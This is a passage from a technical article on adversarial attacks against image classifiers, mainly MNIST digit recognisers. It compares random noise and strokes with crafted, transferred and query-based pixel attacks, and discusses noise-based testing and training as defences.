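| Spatter | 2.24% | 4.00% | 1.87% | 4.80% |
| Dotted line | 1.91% | 6.85% | 4.26% | 1.54% |
| Zigzag | 8.21% | 29.91% | 16.17% | 3.81% |
| Stripe | 8.53% | 37.46% | 69.70% | 75.61% |

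A zigzag reduced the ordinary network's accuracy more than either kind of noise, but a dotted line reduced it hardly more than shot noise did. The zigzag caused the network to misclassify between 7.4% and 8.2% of the test digits that it had classified correctly before. This is a range because up to 0.78% of the test digits could have been wrong both before and after. Mu and Gilmer's dataset contains one fixed version of each digit per corruption, so the range describes a single random draw.

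These rates depend heavily on how severe Mu and Gilmer made each corruption. They set each severity separately, at a level that lowers accuracy but leaves the digit readable, and they don't give the L2 sizes. The zigzag may do more damage than the dotted line simply because it contains more ink. They also wrote a corruption that draws plain random lines, which would be the simplest test of a stroke. They left it out of the final 15, and their accuracy tables don't include it.

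The ranking of the corruptions also changes with the classifier. ABS made fewer errors than the ordinary network on dotted lines and zigzags but misclassified three-quarters of the striped digits. The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on every corruption in the table. Mu and Gilmer cite an explanation from earlier work, that networks trained against PGD on MNIST learn to apply a threshold at about half ink. Such a threshold removes small changes but not strokes at full ink. It could even strengthen a corruption by turning a grey stretch of line, slightly above the threshold, into solid ink. The adversarially trained and ordinary networks also differ in design, so training may not explain the whole gap between them.

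*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that adversarial training did not significantly improve accuracy on MNIST-C and severely reduced it in some cases. Training with random noise did raise average accuracy across the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.5 raised it most. Several of those corruptions are closely related to noise, so the average gain is only weak evidence that noise training protects against strokes.

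Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on all of their 31 corruptions except zigzags, and its error rate on zigzagged digits fell from 8.21% to 3.87%. The other 30 corruptions included plain and dotted lines, which may explain the improvement. When they left out stripes instead, the error rate on striped digits rose from 8.53% to 24.64%.

### Ink, background and edges

A random stroke may cross blank background, existing ink or the edge between them. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, tested these regions separately, using scattered pixels instead of strokes. They altered up to 200 pixels per image, chosen at random from the whole image, the background, the ink or the edges. An edge pixel is lighter than mid-grey and touches a darker one, or the reverse, so altering it makes the pen stroke ragged, as in untidy handwriting.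 They enlarged the digits to 56 by 56 pixels and altered two-by-two blocks, each equivalent to one original pixel.

The table gives the accuracy of their five networks after changes to 40 pixels. All except the last are convolutional.

| Network | No change | Any pixels | Background | Ink | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.20% | 81.25% | 81.59% | 87.93% | 82.31% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 99.30% | 93.83% | 94.26% | 93.19% | 87.38% |
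| VGG-19 | 99.31% | 93.98% | 94.51% | 97.36% | 92.98% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 98.70% | 87.02% | 85.99% | 92.05% | 82.63% |
| Fully connected | 97.12% | 87.82% | 89.07% | 87.41% | 91.88% |

Changes to the edges did the most damage in three of the four convolutional networks, but the least in the fully connected one. Convolutional networks detect edges, so this pattern makes sense, although five networks are too few to establish it. Choosing pixels from the whole image gave nearly the same results as choosing them from the background, because most of an MNIST image is background.

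Three of the convolutional networks lost more accuracy from new ink on the background than from changes to existing ink. This doesn't necessarily mean that adding ink is worse than removing it, because the changes to existing ink also add a little. They replace a pixel value $b$, on a scale from 0 to 255, with $(255-b)/2$. Full ink becomes blank, but a faint grey of 50 becomes 102, which is darker on the page. The formula darkens every grey pixel below 85.

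Accuracy loss varies more between networks than between regions. Altering forty background pixels lowers accuracy by 4.8 percentage points for VGG-19 and 17.6 for ResNet-50, although the two networks are almost equally accurate on unaltered digits.

Even scattered ink did more damage than its L2 size would suggest. Taking ten background pixels to full ink, a change with an L2 size of at most 3.2, lowered the accuracy of the five networks by between 0.3 and 3.5 points. Uniform noise within 0.3, with an L2 size of about 4.8 before clipping, lowered the accuracy of Robey's convolutional network by only about half a point. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but four of the five lost more accuracy from the ten pixels than Robey's network did from the noise. The flat calculation with ρ = 0 predicts the opposite. It probably fails because the altered pixels all gain ink, so their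 average effect isn't zero, and because such large changes to single pixels take a network beyond the range in which its slopes hold.

The results from Mu and Gilmer and from Cheng and Hu don't show how much of the damage from a stroke comes from its pixels being connected. A controlled experiment, which neither paper includes, would add the same number of inked pixels to the same digits, once as a connected stroke and once scattered, and test both on the same network. With many draws per digit, it would also show whether strokes and noise cause errors on the same fragile digits.

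### Strokes placed by a search

Several groups have drawn strokes on images to fool a classifier, but they used colour photographs and different models, and they optimised the strokes. An optimised stroke is a crafted perturbation, even if the search for it begins with random ones. One of the four search methods Giulivi and colleagues use is random search, which tries many strokes on the classifier and keeps the best, so its success rate isn't the flip rate of a single random stroke.

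Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, started with a population of random scratches, tried each on the classifier, and repeatedly combined and altered the more successful ones. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, drew straight black lines about as thick as a whiteboard marker's on 500 photographs from ImageNet. Their program added ten random lines every 100 steps, discarded the least useful ones and used gradients to adjust the endpoints of the rest. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, used gradients to shape black curves drawn on photographs from Caltech-101. These last two attacks succeeded if the classifier's answer changed at all.

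| Study | Classifier | Optimised strokes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jere and colleagues | ResNet-50 | One straight line in one colour | 61.1% |
| Jere and colleagues | ResNet-50 | One curve in one colour | 66.25% |
| Jere and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Three curves | 92.06% |
| Khachaturov and colleagues | YOLOv8 | One black line | 15.2% |
| Khachaturov and colleagues | YOLOv8 | Four black lines | 54.8% |
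| Khachaturov and colleagues | YOLOv8 | Twelve black lines | 87.8% |
| Nara and Matsui | ResNet-50 | One black curve | 16% |
| Nara and Matsui | ResNet-50 | Three black curves | 62% |
| Nara and Matsui | Vision transformer | One black curve | 13% |
| Nara and Matsui | Vision transformer | Three black curves | 43% |

Jere and colleagues report even higher success rates in their abstract, 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10, for scratches in random positions. However, the search could give each pixel of a scratch its own colour, including values outside the valid range, so no pen or printer could produce such a scratch. When they kept the positions fixed and the colours valid, the attack succeeded only about 2% of the time.

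That 2% is their closest figure to a result for random strokes, but the search still optimised the colours, which would make the figure too high for a truly random scratch. It may also be too low, because a different search method might have found better colours and because causing a chosen wrong answer is harder than causing any wrong answer.

Neither Khachaturov and colleagues nor Nara and Matsui report how often unoptimised random strokes succeed, but their results suggest an upper limit. Up to 10,000 steps of optimisation found a successful single line for only 15.2% of the photographs, so one random line of the same kind should change the classification of fewer. A random line can occasionally succeed where the search failed, but this would have to happen often to change the conclusion.

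Hand-drawn copies show how much the exact position of a stroke matters. Khachaturov and colleagues asked four people to copy the computer's lines onto printed photographs. They excluded the roughly one-third of unaltered photographs on which printing and scanning alone changed the classifier's answer. The copies changed the answer on only 46.2% of the remaining photographs where the computer's own lines had done so. This figure rose to 77.8% when the search had allowed for drawing errors by randomly shifting the endpoints and erasing parts of the lines. Small drawing errors were therefore often enough to make a stroke fail, and a random stroke is usually much further from a successful position than a careful copy is.

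Nara and Matsui also allowed for misplacement, and had 20 volunteers redraw the curves. On ResNet-50, 52 of the 64 successful single curves still worked when redrawn, as did 208 of the 247 sets of three. But fewer than 30% of the redrawn curves succeeded on the network they had not been designed for. The success of most of these strokes depends on the particular classifier, not simply on how much black they add.

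These rates are not a good guide to MNIST. Nara and Matsui drew curves 1.5 pixels wide on images 224 pixels across. A one-pixel line on MNIST takes up about five times as large a share of the image's width. A black line on a photograph of a leopard also looks like an addition to the scene, whereas a stroke on MNIST has the same colour and often the same thickness as the digit. Both differences should make random strokes more harmful on MNIST than on photographs. Nara and Matsui considered MNIST unsuitable for their experiment because people can't easily draw on such low-resolution images.

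### When the new answer may be right

A horizontal bar at the top of a 1 turns it into a 7. A curve that closes the gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8, and a short line across the top of an open 4 can make it a 9. A classifier that changes its answer to the new digit in these cases is correct. Other strokes of the same length don't change the digit. For example, many people write a 7 with a bar through the middle, and some write a 0 with a slash.

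Few random strokes land in the right place to make a new digit, but those that do are especially likely to flip the classifier's prediction, so they will make up a larger share of the flips than of the strokes. Nara and Matsui acknowledge the same problem with their optimised strokes, some of which destroy the meaning of the photograph.

Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that their corruptions preserve the digits and judged that people could easily read most of the images that the ordinary network got wrong, but they didn't measure human accuracy. After further training on zigzagged digits, the same network classified 99.05% of the zigzagged test digits as the original digit, which gives their judgement some numerical support. The network could hardly have done so well if many of the zigzags had turned one digit into another or made it illegible. Most of the original 8.21% must therefore have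 been errors that a better classifier could avoid. A trained network might still recognise a zigzagged digit by details that a person would miss, so 99.05% isn't an estimate of human accuracy.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) recruited 200 people online to view 100 MNIST digits with crafted perturbations that had changed a LeNet's answer. They analysed the answers of 164 participants, after excluding those who hadn't finished or had clicked through too quickly. The perturbations altered up to 14% of the pixels, or about 110, and often covered important parts of the digit.

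Participants guessed which digit the classifier had assigned to each image, choosing from the nine digits other than the original, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Of the participants, 89% did better than chance, and for 73% of the images the group's guesses matched the classifier's answer more often than chance.

This result suggests that many of the perturbations contained visible hints of the new digit, so the classifier's mistakes weren't arbitrary. It doesn't show that the new answers were right, because the participants couldn't choose the original digit. In the earlier research that produced these images, people who could choose any digit still named the original one. Chance was also only 11%, so an image could beat it even if most people guessed wrong. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher perturbations that change every pixel very slightly.

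Researchers who count flips caused by random strokes need to ask people a different question, "Which digit is this?", and accept any of the ten digits or "unreadable" as an answer. Zhou and Firestone asked a question of this kind about meaningless patterns that a network had classified as objects, but not about the digits. Participants should also see the images whose classification did not change. Suppose that strokes on 1,000 digits produce 80 flips, that people agree with the classifier's new answer on 12 of them, and that the classifier keeps its answer on five images that people now read as another digit. The flip rate is 8%, but the classifier has made 73 errors (7.3%), which are 68 of the flips and the five images where it kept its answer.

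## What partial knowledge of the classifier adds

Random noise and random strokes require no knowledge of the classifier, while gradient attacks require its weights. Many attackers would have partial knowledge. They might have similar handwritten digits, for example, or be able to submit images and see the classifier's predictions. Such knowledge helps to the extent that it shows the direction of the nearest decision boundary.

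### Levels of knowledge

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks attackers by the information available to them. The strongest has the network's design, weights and training data, though the design and weights alone are enough to calculate every gradient. The next has only data from the same source as the training set. A weaker attacker can submit chosen images and observe the outputs, which the paper calls having an oracle. The weakest can collect pairs of images and outputs but cannot test altered images. The paper calls this order loose, and on MNIST an attacker who sees detailed outputs can do better than one who has only data.

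An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier and submits one noisy image succeeds with that image's flip probability. If the attacker can see the classifier's answer and try again, the chance of success grows with the number of noise draws. No result influences the next draw, but the attacker still uses the classifier's answers to stop at the first success.

An attacker with labelled digits can average all the 4s, average all the 9s and move a particular 4 in the direction from the first average to the second. This moves it towards a typical 9, but may not be the shortest way across a given classifier's boundary. The attacker can also use the digits to train a substitute network and craft a perturbation against it, which may also work on the target. This is called transfer. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tests both methods on the same MNIST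 models, along with random perturbations and gradients estimated from queries.

### Transfer between networks trained on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues measured how well crafted perturbations transfer between three fully connected networks. They trained two of them on the same 30,000 digits, one with two layers of 100 units and the other with layers of 123 and 456 units. The third also had two layers of 100 units but was trained on the other 30,000 training digits. For each network they crafted perturbations of the test digits and fed the altered digits to the other two. They then enlarged the perturbations to an RMS distortion of 0.1 (an L2 size of 2.8) and repeated the test.

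| Source of the perturbation | Error at an RMS distortion of about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |
| A network trained on the other half of the digits | 5.1% to 8.2% | 22% to 50% |
| A network of another design trained on the same half | 6.25% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| The target itself | 100% | 100% |

These rates include the roughly 2% of test digits that the networks misread unaltered. At the smaller size, a substitute trained on different digits raised the error rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. At the larger size, it caused at least eight times as many errors as noise did, and a substitute trained on the target's own digits was almost as effective as the target itself.

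A crafted perturbation stops just beyond the boundary of the network it was made for, so a small difference between boundaries is enough to make it fail on a second network. Enlarging it helps if it points roughly the right way. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the shortest direction to the second network's boundary. If that boundary is flat, a perturbation with an L2 size of 2.8 moves the image $2.8c$ towards it. Perturbations crafted on these networks had average L2 sizes between 1.6 and 1.7, so a typical digit is misclassified when $c$ exceeds about 0.6. The rates of 22% to 50% suggest that $c$ is around or somewhat below 0.6 between networks trained on different digits, whereas it is typically 0.036 for a random direction. The estimate is rough because boundary distances vary between digits.

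Error rates were not consistently higher or lower when the two networks shared a design. When the enlarged perturbations were transferred between the two networks with layers of 100 units, the error rate was 43% in one direction and 27% in the other. Between networks that differed in both design and training digits, the rates were 22% and 50%. Sharing training digits seems to matter much more, but only one pair of networks shared them.

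### Transfer to other kinds of classifier

In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues used training images to test whether perturbations crafted on one of the six classifiers from their noise comparison caused errors in the others. The last two columns give the errors caused by perturbations crafted on the networks with two hidden layers. These perturbations had average RMS distortions of 0.058 and 0.065.

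| Target | No change | Noise of 0.1 | Crafted on the 100-unit network | Crafted on the 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 28.9% | 38.2% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 10.1% | 13.7% | 14% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0% | 0% | – | 20.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0% | 0% | 6.6% | – |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.8% | 2% | 2.7% |

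The error rates for transferred perturbations range from 2% to 38.2%. Each is higher than the rate for noise on the same target, even though the noise was more than 1.5 times as large. The difference is clearest for the network with layers of 100 units, where perturbations from the 200-unit network caused 20.3% errors and noise almost five times as large caused 5%. Transfer had almost no effect on the linear classifier with λ = 1. Its error rates were 21.1% and 23.8%, but it gets a fifth of the digits wrong without any perturbation.

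Linear classifiers can also serve as substitutes. Perturbations crafted on a linear classifier with λ = 0.01 had an average distortion of 0.1. They caused error rates of 35.9% on the 100-unit network, 27.3% on the 200-unit network and 9.8% on the autoencoder, while noise of the same size caused 0%, 0% and 0.8%.

The classifier with λ = 1 comes close to using class averages. As weight decay grows very strong, the weights for each digit become proportional to the difference between that digit's average image and the average of all images. It is unclear how close λ = 1 comes to this limit, but perturbations crafted on this classifier caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% on the two networks with hidden layers and 34.4% on the autoencoder. These perturbations were large, with an average distortion of 0.14 (an L2 size of 3.9), but random noise of 0.3, about twice that size, caused no more than 5%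 error on any of the three. A crude summary of what distinguishes the digits therefore appears to help an attacker far more than a random direction does.

The most accurate linear classifier, trained with λ = 0.0001, was the worst substitute. Its perturbations, of size 0.062, caused only 2% to 3.9% errors on the other three kinds of network. Their smaller size may be part of the reason. Weak decay also lets the weights fit accidental details of the training digits, and another network need not fit the same details.

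### Gradients from the target's answers

An attacker who can submit images may see only the predicted digit, or may also see the scores or probabilities. The predicted digit shows which side of the boundary an image is on. Scores also show whether a small change has moved the image closer to the boundary, which is enough to estimate the gradient.

Let $F_k(x)$ be the score for digit $k$ and $e_i$ an image in which pixel $i$ is 1 and all the others are 0. The slope of the score at pixel $i$ is approximately

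$$\frac{F_k(x + h\,e_i) - F_k(x)}{h}$$

for a small step $h$. One query for the original and one for each pixel, 785 in all, give the slopes of all ten scores.

In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) tried this with $h = 0.001$ on two MNIST networks, a fully connected one with 97% accuracy and a convolutional one with 99%. Their attack uses the slopes to calculate the shortest perturbation that would give a chosen wrong digit the highest score. It applies a tenth of that perturbation, recalculates the slopes and repeats this about 30 times. A second version leaves blank pixels unchanged, so the altered digit looks as if the pen had delivered ink unevenly. For both versions, estimated slopes gave essentially the same results as exact ones calculated from the weights. Estimating them made the attack slower, since thirty rounds of 785 queries come to about 23,550 per attack.

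However, the experiment gave the attacker very precise access. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round away a step of 0.001, which is smaller than one grey level, so the attacker would need larger steps. Rounding the scores to a few decimal places could also hide the effect of a small step.

The slopes also show which wrong digit is closest. For 1,000 images, Beerens and Higham recorded which wrong digit needed the smallest perturbation. The closest digit was 9 for 64% of the 4s and 3 for 53% of the 5s. For the 9s, it was 7 in 42% of cases and 4 in 23%. When the attack had to leave the background blank, 4 became the easiest target for 63% of the 9s. Beerens and Higham suggest this is because a common way of writing a 4 looks like a 9 without the top of its loop.

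Slopes at the original image are less reliable for identifying the most vulnerable digits. Beerens and Higham took 1,000 correctly classified test images and computed each one's condition number, which measures how strongly the scores can respond to a small relative change in the pixels. Its correlation with the size of the perturbation the attack needed was −0.52, so more sensitive images tended to need smaller perturbations, but there were many exceptions. The condition number leaves out how far the correct digit's score is above the others, which also affects the distance to the decision boundary.

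If the target returns only its predicted digit, a single small change to the image normally reveals nothing, because the prediction stays the same. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe an earlier method in which the attacker submits many images, trains a substitute on them using the target's answers as labels, and attacks the substitute. Success then depends again on whether the attack transfers to the target. They consider their own search more direct because it works on the target itself, but it needs the probability of the correct class.

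### How feedback steers a random search

An attacker who can see the classifier's score for the correct digit can use it to guide a random search. The attacker proposes a random change to the image, checks the score and keeps the change only if the score has fallen.

In a hypothetical example, a linear classifier reads an image of 100 grey pixels, all far enough from blank and full ink that clipping doesn't matter. Its score for "4" is 2.95 higher than its score for "9". Changing any pixel by 0.1 changes this gap by 0.1. For each pixel, one direction of change, darkening or lightening, shrinks the gap and the other widens it, but the attacker doesn't know which direction shrinks it.

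A blind draw moves each of the 100 pixels by 0.1 in a random direction. The answer flips only if at least 65 of the 100 directions are right, which happens in 0.18% of draws, so the attacker needs about 570 draws on average.

With feedback, the attacker takes one pixel at a time, in random order, and tries a random direction. If the lead grows, the attacker undoes the change and tries the opposite direction. The search might begin like this:

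| Query | Proposed change | Lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.95 | – |
| 2 | Pixel 17 darker | 2.85 | Keep |
| 3 | Pixel 62 darker | 2.95 | Undo |
| 4 | Pixel 62 lighter | 2.75 | Keep |
| 5 | Pixel 8 lighter | 2.65 | Keep |

Each pixel takes one or two queries, 1.5 on average, and every kept change lowers the lead by 0.1. After 30 pixels the lead is −0.05 and the answer is "9". This takes about 46 queries, including the one for the original image. The final perturbation is smaller than a blind one, with an L2 size of 0.55 instead of 1, because 70 pixels are unchanged.

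The advantage of feedback grows quickly with the distance to the boundary. If the lead is 5.95, a blind draw needs at least 80 correct directions, which takes about 1.8 billion draws on average. The search with feedback needs 60 pixels and about 91 queries. Doubling the lead doubles the number of queries in the search but multiplies the average number of blind draws by about three million.

Only the order of the pixels and the direction tried first are random. By keeping or undoing each change, the attacker recovers the sign of the gradient one pixel at a time. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan similarly say that their local search implicitly approximates the gradient by testing how a few pixels affect the output in each round. If the invented classifier returned only its predicted digit, it would return "4" until the last change, and the attacker would have no basis for choosing which changes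 to keep.

### Choosing a few pixels

To choose which few pixels to change, Papernot and colleagues calculated exactly how each of the ten outputs responds to each of the 784 pixels, which takes 7,840 slopes. They used these slopes to build a saliency map, which ranks the pixels by how much a change would raise the output for a chosen wrong digit and lower the outputs for the others. The attack changes the highest-ranked pixels and recalculates the map until the network outputs the chosen digit or the attack reaches its limit.

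Against a LeNet trained on MNIST, the method produced the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. The L2 size of a 32-pixel change is at most 5.7, which would require every changed pixel to go from blank to full ink. In the paper's illustration, the perturbations range from 0.26% of the image, or two pixels, to 13.78%, or 108 pixels.

SCAR uses only the target's probabilities, not its slopes. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues designed it for images in which every pixel is black or white, so a pixel can only be changed by inverting it (*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, 2020). In the simplest version, Vanilla-SCAR, the attacker tries inverting each pixel separately, keeps the inversion that most lowers the probability of the correct digit, and repeats the process on the new image.

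Vanilla-SCAR was tested on 100 MNIST digits rounded to black and white, ten of each kind, all of which a convolutional network with 99.0% accuracy had classified correctly. It made the network misclassify 80% of them by inverting at most seven pixels in each, though with only 100 digits that figure is uncertain by about eight points either way. Seven inversions have an L2 size of 2.6, but the attack tries all 784 pixels before each inversion, so making seven takes nearly 5,500 queries.

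SCAR changed seven pixels using the classifier's probabilities, and Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map method changed 32 using its slopes. We can't conclude from these counts that probabilities are more useful, because the tests differed. The saliency-map method had to produce a particular wrong digit, while any wrong digit counted for SCAR. The networks and images were also different. In addition, the figure of 32 is an average over all the digits, while the figure of seven leaves out the hardest fifth.

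Changing randomly chosen pixels causes far fewer errors. In Cheng and Hu's experiment, random changes to 40 pixels lowered the accuracy of five networks by 5 to 18 percentage points. Forty random pixels were therefore too few to flip 80% of the digits, and Cheng and Hu didn't measure how many it would take.

The flat model gives a rough estimate of the gap between chosen and random pixels. Suppose the effects of inverting each of the 784 pixels follow a bell curve with mean zero. The seven most harmful inversions together would then move the image about 0.68 towards the boundary. Inverting 40 random pixels typically moves it only 0.22, towards the boundary or away from it. For a digit at a distance of 0.68, seven chosen pixels would be enough, while 40 random ones would succeed about once in a thousand draws. The actual error rates for random pixels are much higher, probably because some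 digits are closer to the boundary and because the effect of new ink doesn't average out.

### When feedback is too easily satisfied

Balkanski and colleagues also tested an attack called SimBA, which picks a pixel at random and inverts it if this lowers the probability of the correct digit. It works like the search in the invented example and needs very few queries, but its success rate levelled off at about 40%. The experiment let each attack change at most one pixel for every five inked pixels in the digit, or 20 pixels for a digit with 100 inked ones. SimBA accepts any improvement, however slight, so it used up its allowance on pixels that had little effect.

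The bell-curve model is consistent with this. The average accepted inversion has less than a third of the average effect of the seven best, so a digit that needs seven pixels from Vanilla-SCAR would need about 24 from SimBA, more than the limit of 20. In the invented example, all pixels had the same influence, so accepting any improvement had no disadvantage. Real classifiers can be even less favourable to random proposals. When Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract, a widely used program for reading printed text, most single inversions in an image of the word "idle" raised its confidence in the right answer.

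Another attack in their comparison, Pointwise, uses only the predicted digit. It adds random black and white pixels until the classifier gives a wrong answer, then restores the changed pixels one by one as long as the answer stays wrong. The first stage is random, and only the second is guided by the classifier's answers. Once the image is misclassified, the predicted digit is enough to show whether a pixel can be restored without correcting the answer. Pointwise changed the classifier's answer on about 85% of the digits, though it altered more pixels on average than SCAR.

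The full version of SCAR uses the results of earlier queries to reduce the number it needs. Harmful pixels tend to have harmful neighbours and often stay harmful from one round to the next. SCAR therefore begins each round with the eight neighbours of the last inverted pixel and any pixels that had a large effect before. If none of them lowers the probability of the correct digit by at least 0.1, it tries all the pixels along the edges of the strokes. Changes along the edges are harder to notice because they look like slightly ragged handwriting. SCAR needed significantly fewer queries than Vanilla-SCAR and only slightly more pixels.

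*GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a substitute network's gradients to choose which pixels to try first, then queries the target classifier to decide which changes to keep. The attack achieved high success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the paper doesn't test it on MNIST. The substitute is there only to save queries, so a poor one slows the attack but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

Balkanski and colleagues also tried their method on commercial software that reads bank cheques and reports its confidence. The software reads the amount once in figures and once in words, so an attack has to change both readings to the same wrong amount. It succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. When it succeeded and the software was confident of the wrong amount, the attack inverted an average of about 12 pixels using 1,615 queries for the figures, and about 15 pixels using 8,757 queries for the words.

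Even full knowledge of a classifier doesn't help an attacker if the decision boundary is too far from the image. Balkanski and colleagues prove that, for some linear classifiers, every class has at least one black-and-white image whose classification stays the same when any small set of pixels is inverted. For 784 pixels and ten classes, their formula guarantees an image that withstands any 165 inversions. These classifiers come from a mathematical construction, and the images need not look like digits. The trained network was much easier to attack. For four-fifths of its digits, changing seven or fewer pixels was enough to produce a wrong answer.

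## Noise as a test and as a defence

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores can find perturbations that fool it far more efficiently than by trying random noise. Developers still use noise to test classifiers because it takes little computation, works on any classifier and requires no access to the weights. They also add noise to the training images, or to the images that a trained classifier receives, in the hope of protecting the classifier against crafted perturbations.

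### What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester adds noise to one digit 2,000 times and the answer never changes. With a flip probability of $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip probability is at most 0.15%. For $N$ draws without a flip, the limit is close to $3/N$. If the tester instead draws noise once for each of 10,000 test digits and again sees no flip, the average flip probability is at most about 0.03%, with the same confidence. Four of those digits could still flip half the time, because there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would flip on its single draw.

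Neither result limits how close the nearest crafted perturbation can be, because the flip probability depends on how much of the noise lands on misclassified images, not on how near the closest one is. If a flat layer of misclassified images lay 0.1 from a digit and were only 0.00001 thick, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would land in it about once in 41,000 draws, so a test with 2,000 draws would miss it 95% of the time. An attacker would need a perturbation of only 0.1 to reach it.

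Converting a flip probability into a distance from the image to the decision boundary requires an assumption about the boundary's shape. If the boundary is flat and the flip probability is at most 0.15%, the distance is at least 2.97σ. The noise is about 28σ long, so even in this favourable case a crafted perturbation just over a tenth as long may flip the classification. A billion draws without a flip would raise that fraction only to about a fifth.

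*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* defines two kinds of stability that separate these questions. A classifier $f$ is ε-stable at an image $x$ if

$$f(x+r) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ with } \|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

It is ε-stable with confidence υ if, for random $r$ drawn from a stated distribution within the same distance,

$$P\big(f(x+r) = f(x)\big) \ge \upsilon.$$

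A bank worried about dirty scanners needs its cheque reader to be stable under random noise that resembles real dirt, while a bank worried about fraud needs stability under crafted perturbations. Stability under crafted perturbations implies stability under random noise, but even a confidence of 99.99% doesn't imply stability under crafted perturbations.

### An accurate classifier that noise defeats

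High accuracy on unaltered images doesn't guarantee even the weaker kind of stability, which is stability under random noise. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs that is accurate but fails under weak noise. The construction starts with an ordinary network that classifies 92.0% of test images correctly, and 87.3% after random changes of up to 8 grey levels out of 255. A second network, trained only to estimate how probable an image is, gives less typical images higher scores. The score exceeds 4.5 for 175 of the 10,000 test images and for 9,874 of the noisy ones.

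The constructed classifier gives the ordinary network's answer when the score is below 4.5 and a random label otherwise. Song and colleagues estimate from the separate rates that its accuracy is 90.6% on unaltered images and 11.0% on noisy ones. They did not measure these accuracies directly, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

An MNIST version needs no second network. Every MNIST digit fits in a 20-by-20 box, so it has at most 400 nonblank pixels. Any good classifier can be changed to answer at random whenever an image has more than 400 nonblank pixels, and its accuracy on MNIST will stay exactly the same. After clipping, Gaussian noise leaves about half of the blank pixels slightly grey, so a digit with 100 inked pixels ends up with about 440 nonblank ones. The classifier then guesses, however weak the noise is, unless the image file rounds the small changes away.

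In both constructions, nearly every direction away from any ordinary image leads to a wrong answer, so a random change now usually causes an error. Song and colleagues attribute the noise tolerance of ordinary networks to inductive bias, the tendency of a design and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The MNIST images themselves do not require a classifier to tolerate noise.

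### Training on noise

Training can also demand stability directly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares two ways of doing so on MNIST. In adversarial training, the network learns from each digit and from a version altered by the gradient-sign method, with equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\,y\big).$$

The procedure recalculates the perturbation as the weights change, so the network keeps training on perturbations that exploit its current weaknesses. For comparison, the researchers trained maxout networks with random changes. One trained on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by the full limit ε, and another trained on digits with uniform noise within that limit. They then attacked the networks with the gradient-sign method.

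| Training | Errors under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random signs | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The noise made almost no difference. In many cases, according to the paper, it even makes the digit easier to classify. Random changes of 0.25 per pixel typically shift a linear score only as much as a crafted perturbation of about 0.01 per pixel, so training with this noise prepares the network only for very weak attacks.

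Adversarial training also improved accuracy on unaltered digits. It reduced the error rate of the original maxout network from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger network with 1,600 units per layer, the error rate was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with it.

The 17.9% error rate probably understates the remaining weakness. Perturbations crafted on the adversarially trained network produced that rate, but perturbations crafted on an ordinarily trained network raised it to 19.6%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat the opposite result as a sign that a defence has made the gradients misleading without removing the errors. Adversarial training with the multi-step PGD attack is less prone to this problem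 because it doesn't rely on a single gradient.

### Noise training on photographs

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* reports a larger noise-training experiment on CIFAR-10. For each of nine pairs of classes, such as cats and deer, the researchers trained a convolutional network to tell the two apart, adding fresh noise to every training image. They tested the networks without noise and attacked them as in their Fashion-MNIST experiment, up to an L2 size of 5. The table shows the test results for uniform noise with different limits, averaged over the nine pairs.

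| Limit on training noise | Approximate L2 size of the noise | Test accuracy | Images that the attack flipped | Average size of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

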